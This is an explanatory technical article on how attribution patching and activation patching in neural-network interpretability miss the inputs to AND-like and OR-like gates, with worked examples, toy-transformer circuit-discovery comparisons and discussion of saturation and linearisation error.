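# Why attribution patching misses inputs to AND gates and OR gates inside neural networks

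## What do activation patching and attribution patching measure?

Activation patching and attribution patching are mechanistic interpretability methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an internal value with the value it had on another input, and measures how much the output changes. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of all such experiments at once, without running them. It needs little enough computation to use on very large language models, but its estimate can be near zero for parts that the behaviour depends on, particularly where several parts combine like the inputs to a logical AND or OR gate.

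### Components, prompts and a metric

The networks studied are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. An attention layer moves information between positions. Each of its attention heads assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then copies a weighted mix of their information to the current one. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds that to the residual stream.

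A component is whatever unit the researcher chooses to overwrite, such as a head, a neuron or a whole layer, usually at one token position. A more recent choice is the sparse-autoencoder feature. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use these features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* because they consider single neurons rarely interpretable. They train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its coefficient on a given prompt can be overwritten like any other activation. The sum is only approximate (in their small model it missed between 1% and 15% of the variance), so they treat the remainder as a separate component.

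The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences in which two people appear and one of them gives something away. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses this pair:

- Clean prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (answer: "Mary")
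- Corrupted prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" (answer: "John")

The clean run is the model's computation on the first prompt, which shows the behaviour under study, and the corrupted run is its computation on the second, which differs by one word. Both prompts are in English, contain the same two names and need a name as the next word, so whatever the model computes about those shared features is much the same in both runs, and exchanging values between the runs barely changes it. A matched pair therefore helps isolate the components that respond to the difference, but hides those that handle what the prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and another about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds components that handle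 the person but misses any that establish that the answer is a country.

Finally, patching needs a single number to measure. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. For IOI the usual metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Nanda advises against using the probability of the right answer, because probability depends exponentially on the logits, and a patch that recovers half of the logit difference can appear to have almost no effect.

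### Patching one component, or several

An exact patch takes two runs. The researcher first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the activations. The second run uses the clean prompt, but when the computation reaches component $n$, the saved corrupted value replaces the value that the model has just computed. Everything after that point is recomputed from the altered value. Write $x$ for the clean prompt, $x'$ for the corrupted one, $n(x')$ for the component's value on the corrupted prompt and $L$ for the metric. The effect of this single patch, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define it, is

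$$I(n) = L\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - L(x).$$

If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean run and 2.0 after the patch, the effect is −1.5.

A joint patch overwrites several components in the same run. The interaction of two components $m$ and $n$ is the difference between their joint effect, $I(\{m,n\})$, and the sum of their individual effects, $I(m) + I(n)$. If the interaction is zero, the components contribute independently, and patching them one at a time is enough to find their joint effect. If it is large, the effect of one component depends on the state of the other, and patching them one at a time can miss both.

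The definition above puts corrupted values into the clean run, which is called noising. Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run. Noising shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour, and denoising shows which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. One reason is that a late component's clean value reflects the clean values upstream of it, so patching it into the corrupted run can restore the answer even though the earlier components it depends on stay corrupted. Kramár and colleagues use noising, while Nanda's post mostly uses denoising.

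### The first-order estimate

Attribution patching replaces the second run with a derivative. Let $a$ be the component's activation on the clean run, $a'$ its activation on the corrupted run, and $\delta = a' - a$ the change that the patch makes. Now imagine making the change gradually. Let $F(t)$ be the metric when the component has the value $a + t\delta$ and the model recomputes everything downstream. Then $F(0)$ is the clean run, $F(1)$ is the patched run, and the exact effect is $F(1) - F(0)$. A Taylor expansion around the clean run gives

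$$F(1) - F(0) = F'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}F''(0) + \dots$$

Keep the first term and drop the rest. By the chain rule, $F'(0)$ is the activation difference multiplied by the gradient of the metric, so the estimate is

$$\hat{I}(n) = (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a L \,\Big|_{\text{clean run}}.$$

For a head or a layer, $a$ is a vector, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a neuron, it is ordinary multiplication. Suppose a neuron has activation 2.0 on the clean run and 0.5 on the corrupted run, and the metric rises by 0.4 per unit of activation near the clean value. The estimate is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6. This extends the metric's tangent at the clean activation to the corrupted activation. The estimate is exact if the metric is linear between the two activations. Otherwise it differs from the true effect by a linearisation error, $I(n) - \hat{I}(n)$.

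Denoising uses the same formula with the runs exchanged, so the difference is $a - a'$ and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. In both cases, the gradient comes from the run that receives the patch, before patching. Noising and denoising estimates therefore use gradients at two different points, and these gradients can be very different.

Because attribution patching relies on the gradient at the unpatched run, it cannot use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular metric that measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the unpatched run is at its minimum. The gradient there is the zero vector, so every component scores zero.

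Because attribution patching is a linear approximation, its estimates add up. The score of an attention layer is the sum of the scores of its heads, and the score of a head is the sum of its scores over token positions. This is convenient, but it also means that the estimated effect of patching two components in the same layer together is always the sum of their separate estimates, so the estimated interaction between them is zero whatever the network computes.

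### What the estimate saves

Exact patching requires one forward pass (one run of the model) for each component and each prompt pair. Attribution patching needs two forward passes, to record the clean and corrupted activations, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. The backward pass works from the output towards the input and computes the derivative of the metric with respect to every intermediate activation, so one pass supplies the gradients for all components. Estimating each component's effect then takes only a multiplication and a sum.

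Nanda estimates the speed-up for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four, which makes it roughly 30,000 times faster. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a single 1,024-token prompt, and running a forward pass for each one would be impractical.

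Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in February and March 2022 and later described it in a post, which also sketched a version for connections between components. Syed and colleagues automated this version as edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge runs from the output of an earlier component to the input of a later one. EAP scores each edge by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input, then keeps the edges with the largest scores. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so the saving in computation matters even more for edges. On two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC, an older algorithm that relies on exact patches, at recovering circuits that people had worked out by hand.

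The individual scores were much less impressive. On one of those tasks, completing the documentation of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found a fairly weak relation between EAP scores and exact patches ($R^2 = 0.27$). Inaccurate scores can still produce a useful ranking, which is mostly what people want. Kramár and colleagues sort the components by the size of their estimates, then run exact patches from the top of the list down. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, likewise describe current practice as using fast approximations for the broad search and direct interventions for a short list. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, work with attribution scores for MLP neurons in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

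False negatives matter far more than false positives in a search tool, as Nanda noted when introducing attribution patching. If an irrelevant component gets a high score, the exact patch takes one forward pass and is enough to rule it out. But an important component with a score near zero never reaches the short list, so nobody runs the patch that might have corrected the mistake.

### Circuits, and two kinds of gate

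The goal is usually to find a circuit, the subset of components and connections said to carry out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI and tested it for faithfulness and completeness, as many later papers have done. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour on its own. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, they still got 87% of the full model's logit difference. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. Their demanding test of completeness required the circuit and the full model to perform alike after any subset of the circuit's components was removed from both. Later papers, including *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), use a simpler test in which they remove the circuit from the model and check whether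 the behaviour collapses.

A circuit can pass the first test and fail the second. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical paths running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One path alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. Delete it, though, and the other path carries on as if nothing had happened. The two paths feed an OR gate: a unit that is on if at least one of its inputs is on. An AND gate is on only if all its inputs are on. For two inputs A and B:

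| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off |
| on | off | off | on |
| off | on | off | on |
| on | on | on | on |

Activations in a real network are continuous, so "on" and "off" stand for high and low values, and a component only approximates a gate.

A toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda invented for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" is a plausible example of an AND gate. An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combined information, so it activates only when "Peace" follows "Nobel", and it raises the logit of "Prize".

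The IOI circuit contains a possible example of an OR gate. In its last step, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to fail when they knocked out all three at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, copied the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of such a group as an OR gate, since either set of heads is enough. The match is loose, because the backup heads change what they do once the main heads are gone, whereas the inputs of a plain OR gate can all be on from the start. Heads that write the same information at the same time, into a later unit that needs only one copy, are closer to an OR gate.

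If both inputs of an AND gate are off, as they can be in the corrupted run, switching on only one leaves the output off. If both inputs of an OR gate are on, as they can be in the clean run, switching off only one leaves the output on. Attribution patching therefore gives almost no credit to an input of an AND gate while another input is off, or to one of several redundant inputs of an OR gate that is already fully on.

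## Why does an input of an AND gate or an OR gate get no credit?

One common nonlinearity is enough to build both gates, and the results are small enough to work out by hand. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. For inputs $a$ and $b$ that are 1 when on and 0 when off, take

$$\mathrm{AND}(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad \mathrm{OR}(a,b) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b).$$

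The AND gate gives ReLU(1) = 1 when both inputs are on, ReLU(0) = 0 when only one is on, and ReLU(−1) = 0 when neither is on. The OR gate gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 when both inputs are off and 1 otherwise.

Suppose that both inputs are on in the clean run, (1,1), and off in the corrupted run, (0,0), and let the gate's output be the metric. (If the rest of the network multiplies that output by a constant on its way to the logits, every number below grows or shrinks by the same factor.)

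### Two gates in two directions

In denoising, the run that receives the patch has the AND gate at (0,0), where the ReLU's input is −1. Raising $a$ by a small amount, such as 0.01, moves that input to −0.99, and the output stays at 0. The gate is saturated, meaning that it is in a flat region of its nonlinear function, where small changes of the input barely change the output. The gradient is 0, so the first-order estimate for $a$ is (1 − 0) × 0 = 0. The exact patch, which sets $a$ to 1, also leaves the output at ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The same is true of $b$. The output rises to 1 only when both inputs are patched.

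Noising the OR gate is the mirror image. The run is at (1,1), where the ReLU's input is again −1, so the gradient is 0. Switching off $a$ alone leaves the output at 1 because $b$ is still on, but switching off both takes it to 0.

In the other two cases, the gate's gradient is 1 at the starting point. Noising the AND gate starts from (1,1), so the estimate for each input is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, and the exact patch also takes the output from 1 to 0. For denoising the OR gate, the estimate and the exact effect are both +1 for each input.

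| Gate | Direction | Gradient | First-order estimate, each input | Exact single patch, each input | Joint patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | noising | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| AND | denoising | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | noising | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | denoising | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The estimate equals the exact single-patch effect in every row, including the two rows of zeros. The inputs in those two rows are masked, meaning that patching either one alone changes nothing because of the state of the other. The zeros come from changing one input at a time, so computing each patch exactly would give the same result.

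Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point without gradients. They imagine a circuit in which A and B feed C, and only C connects to the output. If C is an AND gate, noising finds all three components, but denoising finds only C. If C is an OR gate, denoising finds all three, but noising finds only C. A researcher who only denoises the AND circuit, or only noises the OR circuit, therefore sees that C matters a great deal but not that A and B drive it.

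Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, on which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at the same bottle at the same moment. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so on a simple reading of the theory neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller argues that it affects every method that intervenes on one component at a time, and that such methods probably miss more than people expect because redundancy is common in neural networks. Denoising an AND gate is like trying the keys to a two-lock safe-deposit box one at a time. Neither key opens the box by itself, though both are needed.

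Many repairs to attribution patching aim to bring its estimate closer to the exact single-patch effect. For a masked input that effect is zero, so even a fully successful repair of this kind would give the input no credit.

### When the estimate must equal the exact patch

The agreement in the table is not an accident of these two formulas. It holds for any function that is affine in each input separately, which means that if all the other inputs stay fixed, the function is a straight line in the remaining one. Such a function has the form

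$$f = u + w\,a,$$

where $u$ and $w$ can depend on the other inputs in any way at all. Patching $a$ to $a'$ changes $f$ by $w(a'-a)$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $w$, so the first-order estimate is $(a'-a)\,w$, which is the same number.

The product $ab$ has this form and agrees with AND whenever the inputs are 0 or 1. So does $a+b-ab$, which agrees with OR. Neither is affine in both inputs jointly, because of the $ab$ term, but that term only shows up when both inputs move. Rewriting the second as $b + (1-b)a$ makes the credit for $a$ easy to read off:

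- For the AND gate, the effect of patching $a$ is $b\,(a'-a)$, so $a$ gets credit only to the extent that $b$ is on.
- For the OR gate, it is $(1-b)(a'-a)$, so $a$ gets credit only to the extent that $b$ is off.

With more inputs, the product of all the other inputs replaces $b$, and the product of one minus each of them replaces $1-b$. So one input that is off masks every other input of an AND gate, and one input that is on masks every other input of an OR gate.

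The ReLU gates are not affine in each input everywhere, because a ReLU has a kink. But during a single patch the other input stays at exactly 0 or 1, and there $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ equals $ab$ for every $a$ between 0 and 1, since both are $a$ when $b$ is 1 and 0 when $b$ is 0. The OR gate matches $a+b-ab$ in the same way. The formulas differ when both inputs are strictly between 0 and 1. At (½, ½), for example, the ReLU version of AND gives 0 and the product gives ¼. With smooth gates, or inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1, the gradient can also be wrong for reasons other than masking.

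The result also holds for truth tables other than AND and OR. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) starts from the well-known fact that any function of on/off inputs can be written in exactly one way as a multilinear polynomial, in which no variable is squared or raised to a higher power. The paper also uses the fact that, because such a polynomial is affine in each variable, switching a variable from 0 to 1 changes the output by exactly the derivative with respect to that variable. Every truth table therefore has a continuous version on which attribution patching makes no error, and its masked inputs still score zero.

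Some truth tables are worse than AND and OR because every input gets zero credit in both directions, from both the gradient and the exact patch. One example is a unit that is on if at least two of its three inputs are on, which two ReLUs can build as $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$, where $s$ is the sum of the inputs. Switching one input off from (1,1,1) leaves two on, so the output stays at 1. Switching one input on from (0,0,0) leaves only one on, so the output stays at 0. The gradient is also zero at both points.

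### The interaction between two inputs

Single patches miss the interaction between the two inputs, which is the joint effect minus the two single effects. For the AND gate, the interaction is 1 − (0 + 0) = +1 under denoising and −1 − (−1 − 1) = +1 under noising. For the OR gate, it is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 under denoising and −1 − (0 + 0) = −1 under noising.

The direction makes no difference, because both calculations combine the same four outputs with the same signs:

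$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

This is also the coefficient of $ab$ in the multilinear polynomial, which is +1 in $ab$ and −1 in $a+b-ab$.

The sign does depend on the direction under another common convention, so it is worth being careful when reading papers. People often count a noising effect as a drop, so that damage to the behaviour is positive, and a denoising effect as a recovery, so that repair is positive. Counting drops reverses every sign in the noising rows and leaves the denoising rows alone:

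| Gate | Noising, signed change | Noising, drop | Denoising, signed change or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| OR | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Once one input of an AND gate is broken, breaking the other has no further effect, so breaking both lowers the output by less than the sum of the two separate drops. If both inputs start out broken, fixing only one restores nothing, so fixing both restores more than the sum of the two separate recoveries.

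*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses both sign conventions. It defines the interaction between a component and the rest of the model with the four-output formula above, so the interaction is positive for an AND gate. For two components that are noised together, it measures drops in the output instead, so the interaction is negative for the same gate.

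They also prove an identity that connects the two directions. A component's drop under noising equals its recovery under denoising plus its interaction with the rest of the model. For an input of the AND gate this reads 1 = 0 + 1, and for an input of the OR gate 0 = 1 − 1. If noising and denoising disagree about a component, then, the gap is exactly the interaction, and exact patching has it just as much as any approximation does. (Vaidvanathan and colleagues used exact patches throughout, to keep approximation error out of the question.)

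For smooth functions, the linearisation error and the interaction depend on different derivatives. The leading part of the linearisation error is the second-order Taylor term along the component's own patch. For two inputs $a$ and $b$, the interaction found by Vaidvanathan and colleagues is the average mixed second derivative (differentiate once with respect to $a$ and once with respect to $b$), multiplied by the sizes of both patches. In $ab$, the second derivative with respect to $a$ alone is 0, so there is no linearisation error. The mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and both patches have size 1, so the interaction is 1. Zhang and Wang leave mixed terms out of their second-order correction to attribution patching because they want to rank components by their separate effects, and because the number of extra computations needed to measure the mixed terms for $n$ components grows with $n^2$.

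Even measuring every pair of inputs would miss larger gates. If an AND gate has three inputs that are all off, denoising two of them leaves the output at 0, so the interaction of the pair is also 0. For an AND gate with $n$ inputs that are all off, denoising has an effect only when it includes all $n$ inputs, and the same is true of noising an OR gate with $n$ inputs that are all on. The attention heads of GPT-2 XL alone form 719,400 pairs and about 287 million triples. Mueller concludes that testing all combinations is infeasible even with fast approximations like attribution patching.

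### Tests on toy transformers

Two groups have run circuit discovery algorithms on transformers built to contain these gates, so the right answer is known in advance. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) and tested it on an OR gate. The transformer has one layer, two attention heads and a residual stream that is a single number wide. Each head writes a 1 into the stream, and the MLP computes the OR of the two. The test uses one prompt, with zeros as the corrupted values. A correct algorithm returns both connections from the heads to the MLP.

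They compared three algorithms:

- ACDC, which removes connections one after another, kept only one of the two heads.
- Subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components by gradient descent, also found one head, along with several unnecessary nodes.
- HISP (head importance score for pruning), which ranks components by a gradient-based score, found neither head. As Conmy and colleagues adapted it, its score is that of attribution patching without the sign.

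Conmy and colleagues take HISP's result to show the limitations of gradients in an idealised case. I think they attribute the result to the wrong cause.

 

In the table of gates above, the exact effect of noising one input of an OR gate is also zero. If HISP had ranked the heads by exact single patches, it would still have missed both. The two algorithms that did better also differ from HISP in that they test a head while other parts of the network are already corrupted. The experiment had no version that patched exactly but always started from the intact model, so it could not separate the two explanations.

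Chen and colleagues extended the test to three gates and both directions. Their transformer also has one layer, two heads and a residual stream of width one. Its input is all zeros, so each head outputs only its bias of 1. Changing the MLP's function turns the same network into an AND gate or an OR gate, with the ReLU formulas used here. For comparison, they added what they call an ADDER gate, which sums its inputs. In this gate the heads output 1 and 1.5, so the result is 2.5 with both active, 1.5 or 1 with one removed, and 0 with neither. The joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction is zero.

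They picked one algorithm to represent each of three types of method. ACDC stands for greedy search and EAP for linear estimation. EdgePruning, which learns how much of each connection to keep, stands for learned masks. All three found both inputs of the ADDER gate in both directions. For the other gates, the number of inputs found was:

| Type of method | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
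|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search (ACDC) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Learned mask (EdgePruning) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Linear estimation (EAP) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

EAP gives a score of zero to exactly the connections whose single-patch effects are zero. Chen and colleagues explain that EAP scores each connection while all the others keep their original values, so the OR gate's second input always keeps the output on. This explanation doesn't depend on any error in the gradient.

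### Why greedy search finds one input

ACDC has an advantage here because it leaves earlier removals in place, not because it uses exact patches. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it swaps in the corrupted value and measures how much further the output distribution moves from the original model's. If the extra change is below a threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently before testing the next one.

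On the OR gate, with noising, this goes as follows:

1. Both inputs are on and the output is 1. ACDC corrupts $a$. The output is still 1, so it removes $a$ permanently.
2. The gate is now at (0,1). ACDC corrupts $b$, the output falls to 0, and it puts $b$ back.

The final circuit for the OR gate contains only $b$. Once ACDC had removed $a$, the output depended on $b$, so ACDC kept $b$. Had it started with $b$, it would have kept $a$ instead. With ten redundant inputs, it would discard the first nine and keep the last. On the AND gate, corrupting either input changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps both. With denoising, ACDC would keep both inputs of the OR gate but only one input of the AND gate.

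Which input survives depends only on the order of the search, so survival isn't evidence that an input matters more. Conmy and colleagues usually searched from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. On one task, they got better results by searching the heads in increasing order.

A gradient method could do the same by computing new gradients after each removal, but it would lose much of attribution patching's speed. It might also fail on this OR gate. Once $a$ is off, the ReLU's input is exactly 0, where the function has a kink, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, sets the slope there to 0. The estimated effect of $b$ would still be 0, although its exact effect is now −1.

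Learned masks also keep only one input of an OR gate, but for a different reason. EdgePruning searches for a small circuit that reproduces the model's output. A circuit with neither input fails to reproduce it, so at least one has to stay. Adding the second input makes the circuit larger without reproducing the output any better, so EdgePruning removes it. According to Chen and colleagues, the mask's starting values determine which input remains.

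For a faithful circuit, finding one input of an OR gate is much better than finding none. Chen and colleagues work out that the smallest faithful circuit needs every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit needs every input of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate. Under noising, ACDC therefore returns enough inputs for faithfulness but not for completeness, and EAP returns too few for either. A faithfulness test in effect patches everything outside the circuit at once, so it turns off both missing inputs of the OR gate and the gate fails. The researcher learns that something is missing, but both inputs still have scores of zero, so the scores can't be used to locate them.

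## When does the gradient miss an effect that an exact patch would find?

A gradient can be zero even when nothing masks the component. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Suppose $x$ is 2 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. The exact patch changes the output from 1 to 0. The gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so the first-order estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, and the linearisation error equals the whole effect.

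Sundararajan and colleagues assigned credit to input features such as pixels, but the same arithmetic applies to internal components. They proposed a rule called sensitivity, under which a feature must get some credit if two inputs differ only in that feature and their predictions differ. Applied to components, the rule requires credit wherever an exact single patch has an effect, so it doesn't cover masked inputs.

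### Gates with smooth edges

The ReLU gates hide this problem when their inputs are exactly 0 or 1. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, brings it out, because it rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Take

$$\mathrm{AND}(a,b) = \sigma(10(a+b-1.5)), \qquad \mathrm{OR}(a,b) = \sigma(10(a+b-0.5)).$$

The AND gate outputs 0.9933 with both inputs on, 0.0067 with one on, and almost exactly 0 with neither. Noising $a$ therefore changes the output by 0.0067 − 0.9933, or about −0.987. The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the gradient with both inputs on is 10 × 0.9933 × 0.0067 = 0.066. The first-order estimate is therefore −0.066, about a fifteenth of the real effect.

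| Gate | Direction | First-order estimate, each input | Exact single patch, each input | Joint patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | noising | −0.066 | −0.987 | −0.993 |
| AND | denoising | +0.000003 | +0.007 | +0.993 |
| OR | noising | −0.000003 | −0.007 | −0.993 |
| OR | denoising | +0.066 | +0.987 | +0.993 |

Swapping "on" and "off" turns an AND gate into an OR gate and vice versa, so denoising an OR input gives an error of the same size as noising an AND input, but with the opposite sign.

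The two middle rows show masked inputs, much as with the ReLU gates, but the other two rows differ. The ReLU version of AND has a slope of 1 when both inputs are on, because a ReLU never levels off at the top. The sigmoid does level off, so the smooth gate is saturated when it is fully on as well as when it is fully off. Noising an AND gate with exact patches identifies both inputs. Attribution patching gives both inputs little credit when noising, and even less when denoising.

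The factor of fifteen comes from using a steepness of 10. For a general steepness $k$, the exact effect divided by the estimate is $(e^{k/2} - e^{-k/2})/k$. This ratio is 1.8 for $k = 4$ and about 1,100 for $k = 20$, so the estimate gets worse as the gate gets closer to an on/off switch. Curves other than the sigmoid can also cause this error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example with an exponential curve in which the output changes by 0.993 while the local gradient is 0.034.

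Taking the gradient at some other single point doesn't reliably help. As $a$ goes from 1 to 0 in the smooth AND gate, the output falls by only 0.041 over the first fifth of the path and 0.041 over the last fifth, with nearly all of the drop in between. The slope at the halfway point is 2.5, which would give an estimate of −2.5, far too large in magnitude. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found a similar pattern for a real connection on the IOI task: the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path between its two activations.

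The error also depends on the direction of the patch. Nanda points out that a patch out of a saturated region gives an estimate near zero, whereas a patch into one gives an estimate that is too large. Suppose that $b$ is on and $a$ is at 0.5, the steepest point of the smooth AND gate. Switching $a$ off lowers the output by 0.49, but the estimated drop is 1.25. The outliers that Syed and colleagues examined on the docstring task were overestimates like this one.

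### Inputs that are partly on

Even the ReLU gates produce linearisation errors once their inputs can take values between 0 and 1. The OR gate $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ is the same as $\min(1, a+b)$. If $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, the sum is 1.2, so the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. Setting $a$ to 0 lowers the output by 0.7, to 0.3, but the gradient estimate of this change is zero.

$b$ also masks 0.2 of the contribution of $a$. Switching off $a$ would have an effect of 0.9 if $b$ were off, but the exact single patch measures only 0.7. As $b$ rises towards 1, the exact effect of $a$ shrinks to 0 while the gradient stays at 0. Masking therefore gradually replaces linearisation error as the reason the effect is missed, with no change in the attribution score.

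Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use this gate to illustrate saturation. They note that the gradient is zero whenever the inputs sum to more than 1, and that when both inputs are 1, switching off either one changes nothing. They treat these observations as one problem, which is reasonable because they wanted a method that gives credit in both situations. The distinction matters for attribution patching because an exact patch is no better than the gradient at (1, 1), but recovers most of the missing credit at (0.9, 0.3).

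The AND gate has the same problem near its lower end. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.4$, the ReLU's input is −0.6, so the gradient is 0. Setting $a$ to 1 raises that input to 0.4, and the output rises by 0.4. Attribution patching would make no error here if the network computed AND as the product $ab$. The size of the error therefore depends on how the network builds the gate, not just on the gate's truth table. Attention heads contain such multiplications, so, as Nanda notes, the immediate effect of patching an attention weight is purely linear.

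### Flat regions in a transformer

Nanda lists several places where a transformer's activations can leave a saturated region, including the negative tail of an MLP neuron's nonlinearity. Another is an attention weight close to 0 or 1. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), the attention score must rise by about $\log(1/\alpha)$ to make a small weight $\alpha$ large, or about 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. Estimates can also be near zero because positive and negative effects along different paths cancel.

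LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before it enters a layer, is a less obvious source of missed effects. In a simplified example with two coordinates, let the stream be (1, 0) on the clean run and (0, 1) on the corrupted run, and let the metric be the first coordinate after dividing the vector by its length. The exact patch takes the metric from 1 to 0. At (1, 0), increasing the first coordinate only lengthens the vector, which doesn't change the metric, and a small step of size $\varepsilon$ in the second coordinate lowers the metric by only about $\varepsilon^2/2$. Both derivatives are therefore zero, and so is the estimate. Patches that are small compared with the whole stream are much less prone to this error, because the rescaling is then almost linear.

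This fits Nanda's comparison of estimated and exact patches on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer, but good for the outputs of the other layers and of individual heads. Nanda had expected residual-stream estimates to be nearly perfect close to the output, and attributes the failure to LayerNorm. For the first MLP layer, Nanda tentatively suggests that it acts as an extension of the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the network). These have only about 50,000 possible values, so a straight line between two of them may not be meaningful.

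Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found a case where this kind of error made circuits unfaithful. They studied subject–verb agreement, such as following "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", and scored every connection in GPT-2 small with EAP, with exact single patches, and with their own method, EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several points. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP did not give a high score to the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the circuit needs to be faithful, while the other methods all did. Since exact single patches found this connection, masking can't explain why EAP missed it.

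Such errors are much more common in some models than in others. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang and colleagues report that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in an example with GPT-2. The estimates were much worse in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into actions, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was only 0.089, which is not statistically significant. For most of the changes tested, the estimates fell further short of the exact effects in later layers. For one type of change, they had the wrong sign, which saturation alone would not explain.

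### When the metric itself is flat

The flat region can also be in the metric rather than in the network. The log probability of the right answer levels off as that probability approaches 1. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one has probability 0.999. A patch that makes them equally likely lowers the logit difference by 6.9 and the log probability by 0.69. But the slope at the clean run is only 0.001 per unit of logit difference, so the gradient estimate is a drop of 0.007. Using the logit difference itself as the metric would remove this error.

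A metric like this distorts a ranking less than a saturated gate does. If the metric depends only on the logit difference, its slope multiplies every component's score on a given prompt by the same number, so their order stays the same. A saturated gate reduces only the credit that passes through it, so its inputs rank lower. The metric's slope does matter when researchers average scores over many prompts, because the prompts on which the model is most confident then contribute very little to the average.

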